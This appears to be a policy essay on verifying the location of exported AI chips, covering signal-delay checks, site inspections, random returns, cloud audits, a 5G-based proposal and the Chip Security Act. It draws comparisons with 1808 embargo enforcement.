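In 1808 the government had one routine way to find out where a cargo shipped along the coast had gone. A merchant who shipped flour from Baltimore to Boston gave a bond in Baltimore. When the flour came ashore, the collector in Boston signed a certificate of landing. The merchant sent it back to Baltimore, where the collector cancelled the bond. If no certificate arrived, the government could sue for the amount of the bond.

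A merchant who had sold the flour in Jamaica could forge the certificate. The collector in Baltimore might not know his Boston colleague's signature, and a letter asking about it took days each way. The duplicate flour certificates that governors sent to the Treasury also guarded against forgery.

A merchant could also admit that he had no certificate and blame a storm, which was harder to disprove than a forgery. Merchants at Eastport needed neither trick, because the certificate was true when the collector signed it and went out of date as soon as a boat took the barrels to Indian Island.

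Any modern check on chips faces the same problems. The evidence should come from the chip itself, not from papers that travel separately. Someone has to repeat the check after delivery, and a rule has to cover chips whose owner cannot account for them.

### Measuring distance by the delay of a signal

The proposal that comes closest would measure how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. Each advanced AI chip already contains a unique secret key that it uses to prove its identity.

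1. The chip's manufacturer keeps a register of public keys, one for each chip. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.
2. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the register.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

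greatest distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the signal travels through ordinary optical fibre, a round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server. The chip may be much closer, because busy equipment and indirect cable routes also add time, but the owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Light covers almost 300 km per millisecond through air or special hollow fibres, so a cautious verifier would allow for 750 km.

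### A Singapore server and a Malaysian chip

Suppose a company has told BIS that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 315 km from a landmark in Singapore. Over a straight fibre, the round trip would take 3.15 milliseconds. Real cables bend, so suppose the fastest reply from one of the chips takes 6 milliseconds. That chip is then within 600 km of the landmark, or 900 km if the owner has an unusually fast link.

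Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 at the fastest possible speed. Even Hainan, the large Chinese island nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away. The 6-millisecond reply rules out both. It does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since the circle around Singapore also includes part of Sumatra. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur could settle that, because a reply to it within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 km of the city, or 150 km if the signal travelled at the fastest possible speed.

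A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen with a good connection or in Kuala Lumpur with a bad one. The verifier can repeat the test a hundred times and look at the fastest result, since a chip in Kuala Lumpur should sometimes reply quickly and one in Shenzhen never can.

This makes the method well suited to Malaysia and Singapore, where the verifier mainly wants to rule out a distant country. It has to be much more precise in Taiwan or northern Vietnam, which are within a few hundred kilometres of mainland China.

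Running the system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the on-chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price in the Earthmade indictment, $12.5 million would buy about 44 AI servers.

### What a delay check misses

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection, so a delay check cannot find one on a ship or in a warehouse. The servers in the Supermicro case may never have run in Southeast Asia, in which case a landmark in Singapore would have received no reply from them. The missing reply would have been a useful warning only if someone had expected one by a certain date.

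The rules therefore need a deadline for a chip's first reply and a limit on how long it can stay silent afterwards. Otherwise, owners could evade the rules by claiming that a server is still in storage, much as captains evaded the embargo in 1808 by blaming storms. Some honest owners will miss the deadline because data centres often wait months for electricity. An inspector could visit the owners who miss it, which is far less work than visiting everyone.

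A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could copy it to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would sign promptly while the chip worked in Shenzhen. This would be like forging a certificate, but harder than faking a collector's signature, because the thief has to defeat the chip's physical protections and each chip has a different key. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone who gained control of a landmark server could report false times.

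A delay check also does not show who is using the chip. A chip in Johor would pass every test even if a Beijing company were renting it over the internet.

### Inspections, cameras and random returns

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. A high rating means state-backed buyers, professional brokers and companies that buy through shell firms would find the method hard to evade. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than tests.

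| Method | Who would do it | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Exporter, outside auditor or BIS | Low | Not invasive |
| Site inspections | BIS or auditor | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Video walkthroughs | BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditor selects, owner ships | High | Relatively invasive |
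| Delay checks | Chip makers build the system, exporters or users start the checks | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter know-your-customer checks | Exporter, auditor or screening service | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those checks | Auditor and BIS | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Auditor | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power supplied | Cloud provider reports to BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |

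The auditors would be private firms accredited by BIS, which has too few staff to do all this itself. No such accreditation exists yet. If exporters choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose business, and BIS would have to revoke the accreditation of lenient ones.

A site inspection compares the serial numbers in the data centre with BIS's records. The high rating depends on the inspector being thorough, because the replica servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried convincing labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for tampered stickers. An inspector could also have a running chip sign a random number, which a replica could not do.

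Video is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that software can generate a false picture in real time. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who covers or moves it is recorded. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Neither method proves that a machine in the picture contains a working AI chip unless the auditor also gets a signed reply from the chip.

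Nuclear inspectors have used cameras in a similar way for years. They also learned the limits of checking only declared sites when inspections in Iraq failed to uncover a secret weapons programme before 1991. Chip inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because missing chips at the declared site in Malaysia are a reason to investigate even if no one has found the hidden data centre in China.

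For a random return, BIS picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to an American embassy or consulate. Staff there check it and return it. BIS does not need to request many chips to detect a large diversion. If a share f of a company's chips is missing, the chance that n random requests include at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

About 50,000 of the 136,000 processors Megaspeed imported, or 37 per cent, did not appear in Nvidia's count. If those processors had left the country, five requests would have had a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and ten requests a 99 per cent chance. If a company had diverted only 2 per cent of its chips, BIS would need about 150 requests for a 95 per cent chance of including a diverted one.

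Taking chips out of servers is a nuisance, but data centres already do it for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacement. BIS could lend the owner a spare chip while the original is out.

A smuggler could retrieve one chip from China before the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. But the Chinese buyer would have to agree to give it up, and doing this repeatedly would be expensive and conspicuous. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

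### Checking buyers and cloud customers

Ordinary know-your-customer checks collect a company's name, address, date of incorporation and financial statements. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the names of the real owners, the size of each shareholding and the addresses where the chips will run. The seller or a commercial screening service would then look for links to companies on American restriction lists.

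These facts would have given Megaspeed's suppliers more to ask about in November 2023. But they describe the buyer only on the day of the sale, and a company can have new owners a month later. The method also depends on public records, which may name a local partner who holds the shares for someone else. Audits could at least establish whether the seller asked. A BIS computer system would match the reports to shipping records and flag any large customer without a report.

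Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business is easier to defeat. The check might expose a small biology laboratory that orders a huge number of chips, but a smuggler can set up a cloud company, for which such an order is normal.

For rented chips, an auditor would go through the cloud provider's billing and usage records and add up the work done for each customer:

total operations = maximum speed × average utilisation × time × number of chips

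Suppose a provider rents 757 H100s, the most that the remote-access rule allows without a licence, to one Chinese customer for 30 days. Each chip can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the customer uses 40 per cent of that:

989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds × 757 ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ operations

A customer that kept the chips for a year would get about twelve times as much without exceeding the rule's threshold. An audit would show the total, and audits of many providers would replace today's rough estimates of how much Chinese companies rent.

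Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates using cloud billing records as possible with existing technology. But each provider's records cover only that provider, and a customer can divide its work among several. BIS could add up reports from different providers if the customer used the same name each time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud.

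Ansari also discusses software that uses power use and network traffic to guess what a customer is doing. In one set of tests it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. It is harder still to tell a language model from a recommender system, as the exemption in the remote-access rule requires.

### A proposal to use 5G

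Delay checks over the internet have to allow for slow replies, so a smuggler can move a chip and still pass. Suppose a chip at the approved site replies in 4 to 14 milliseconds, and the verifier accepts anything up to 14. A smuggler who has moved the chip can place a relay at the approved site and forward the signals over fibre. If the reply would otherwise take 4 milliseconds, forwarding can add up to 10, which is enough for a round trip to a chip 1,000 km away.

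In November 2026 engineers at Texas A&M University proposed reducing this slack by putting a 5G radio in the same sealed package as the AI chip (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, *5G CATS*). A licensed phone company, not the chip's owner, would run a small 5G network at each approved data centre. The signal would go from the base station to the chip without passing through the owner's computers, and the phone company's records would confirm which base station the chip was using.

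The package would also contain a switch. Each time the chip passed a check, it would receive a lease, a signed permission to compute for a limited time. If it failed a check, it would stop computing when the lease ran out and resume after passing one.

The engineers tested the timing in computer simulations, with 20,000 checks on each type of network.

| | Ordinary 5G | Proposed 5G settings |
|---|---|---|
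| Fastest honest reply | 17.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Slowest reply the verifier accepts | 56.4 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Estimated distance a relay could hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Distance from which every relayed reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The two distances for ordinary 5G differ because the estimate assumes that every relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one, though very few are. Even with ordinary 5G, the simulated check detected every relay from 2,000 km, so it might be enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen. The tighter settings would matter more in a place like Taiwan.

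The engineers also looked at honest chips that fail a check by chance. The verifier's limit rejects about one honest reply in a thousand. An earlier design permanently disables a chip after one failure, which would have shut down 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. With leases, none stopped for longer than one check. A separate test that counted repeated failures caught all 20 chips when the relay was 100 km away.

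These timing results are encouraging, but nobody has built the system. The simulation had one chip on an otherwise idle network, whereas a real data centre would have thousands. It left out the check against the phone company's records, and the engineers assumed that nobody could tamper with the package. The design also needs new hardware, so it would not work on chips already sold.

### What Nvidia has built

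In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets a customer monitor its chips across several data centres and could indicate which country they are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

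Fleet Intelligence is voluntary. The customer installs and runs the part that sends the reports and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can also switch it off or remove it. This is little trouble for an honest company that wants to track its equipment, but a smuggler would not use Fleet Intelligence at all. To be useful for enforcement, the reports would have to be compulsory, and missing reports would have to have consequences.

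Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia is also developing location checks based on the communication delay between chips and Nvidia's servers. The checks will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, though developers have already made a basic version work on the H100.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the location requirements now before Congress. He recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

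Both statements could be accurate. Measuring the delay to one chip is simple, but running a reliable system for millions of chips, with customers who try to cheat, is much harder. Still, the H100 prototypes and Nvidia's own development work are strong evidence that the basic method is possible.

### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 with Foster as co-lead, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill. Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

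*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, is a slower and more flexible version. It sets out the following steps.

- Within 210 days of the law's passage, the Secretary reports to Congress on suitable methods and their costs.
- Within 270 days, the Secretary proposes regulations.
- Within a year, the Secretary issues a final rule, and exported chips need a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion.

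Regular audits at the buyer's site can serve as the mechanism instead of a delay check, and so can regular statements by an American company or its subsidiary that it can account for all its chips. The Secretary can set different requirements for different regions and companies, keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, and require reports when a check fails.

The statements by American companies are the weakest option, because they resemble a landing certificate signed by the merchant. The Secretary can rely on them only after finding that the company keeps continuous and secure control of its chips. This is a reasonable way to avoid burdening a large cloud provider that owns and runs its data centres, but it would be a poor choice for a dealer who resells to strangers.

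Huizenga's text does not apply to chips inside the United States. In a case like Earthmade's, the requirement would take effect only at export, when the smuggler was already breaking the law. Manufacturers could close much of this gap by putting the same software on every chip, wherever they first sold it.

The Secretary can also waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other powers have not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. Congress must get 30 days' notice with figures to justify the decision.

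The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the final defence bill on 8 December, and that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week. Negotiators may have changed details since June, but if the one-year deadline survives, the first compulsory checks would come around the end of 2027.

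### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The same defence bill includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's draft in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, whose banking committee questioned Jensen Huang, gave the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

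The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny licences for chips as powerful as the B200, but an administration can change that policy with a new rule, as one did for the H200.

A flat ban is also easier to enforce. If BIS licenses some H200s for China, a smuggled H200 can sit in the same data centre as the legal ones, and an investigator needs serial numbers to tell them apart. The B200 cannot be legally sold to China, so a photograph of one in Shenzhen is strong evidence that someone broke the rules.

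Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. BIS already requires one under the remote-access rule, but a direct instruction from Congress would make the requirement easier to defend in court and harder for a later administration to withdraw.

### Objections to tracking

Sellers and foreign buyers worry that a tracking feature would create a security flaw. Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers another place to look for bugs, and some owners keep their most sensitive machines off the internet for that reason. The simplest protection is to keep the feature small, since it only has to sign a random number and doesn't need access to the customer's data or models. Owners who refuse any outside connection could accept site inspections instead, which the June text allows.

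A related fear is that the United States could switch the chips off remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill requires no GPS tracking or "kill switches". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

Huizenga's June text is less reassuring than that. It states only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, and does not forbid one. The Secretary must also study possible enhancements every year for several years and may then require them. A Malaysian buyer who expects a data centre to run for five years has reason to ask what the later versions will contain. Congress could address much of this concern by prohibiting a kill switch.

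Some of the bill's own supporters want unlicensed chips to be disabled, not just reported by a location check. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Foster's first plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. This would make every customer depend on a working licence system, and an error or a successful attack could shut down legitimate data centres.

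Privacy is a smaller problem for the delay check, which measures distance and reveals nothing about the work. A government register of every chip's location and user is more sensitive, because a competitor could use it to learn how fast a company is expanding. Some countries also restrict the transfer of such data abroad. The June text requires the Secretary to allow for those laws but leaves the regulations to determine how.

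Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for leaving the chip measures out of the defence bill to protect American chipmakers. The industry's main commercial objection is that customers will buy elsewhere. That risk is small while Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China.

Tracking might also help sales. Three companies wrote to congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which cites NBC. All three develop tracking technology, so they would profit from the law. But under the June text, the Secretary would consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A company in Malaysia that now needs a licence for every purchase might accept a monthly check in exchange for fewer applications.

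Trade associations also want proof that the technology works worldwide before it is required. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. A gradual start would meet both sides' concerns. BIS could begin with new chips for the five countries that need licences, treat a failed check only as a reason to inspect, and add penalties once it knew how often chips that had not been diverted fail the check.

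China's distrust is the objection that technical safeguards are least likely to overcome. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and mentioned the calls in Congress for location tracking. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected a year later, when Congress moved to put the three chip measures in the defence bill. A Chinese company may reasonably refuse a chip that reports to servers run by an American firm. Losing those sales would do little harm to a policy meant to deny China chips. Distrust in Malaysia or the Gulf would do more harm, because BIS needs companies there to let inspectors in.

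### Matching measures to leakage routes

Location checks deal with only one of the ways Chinese companies have obtained computing power. The table lists the most relevant measure for each way, including some measures that are not yet in force.

| Route | Main measure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips designed to fall just under the limits | New thresholds or licence letters | Sales continue until BIS acts, and buyers keep the chips |
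| Front companies that order chips from foundries | The foundry's own transistor count and BIS's approval of designers | A designer may hide Chinese control |
| Licensed H200s passed to barred users in China | Statements by buyer and seller | American officials cannot freely inspect Chinese data centres |
| Servers sent on from Malaysia or another third country | Licences, delay checks and random returns | Chips that never come online, and routes through countries without a licence requirement |
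| Smuggling by an American dealer | Customer checks and a register of serial numbers | The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States |
| Purchases by subsidiaries of listed companies | The affiliates rule | BIS has suspended it until January 2027, and it misses stakes below half |
| Chips rented abroad | The remote-access rule and audits of cloud providers | Customers can split contracts or hide their owners |
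| Chips that Chinese companies use inside the United States | The Remote Access Security Act | Congress has not passed it |
| Chips already smuggled into China | Refusing repairs and software updates | Local technicians can keep many of them running for years |
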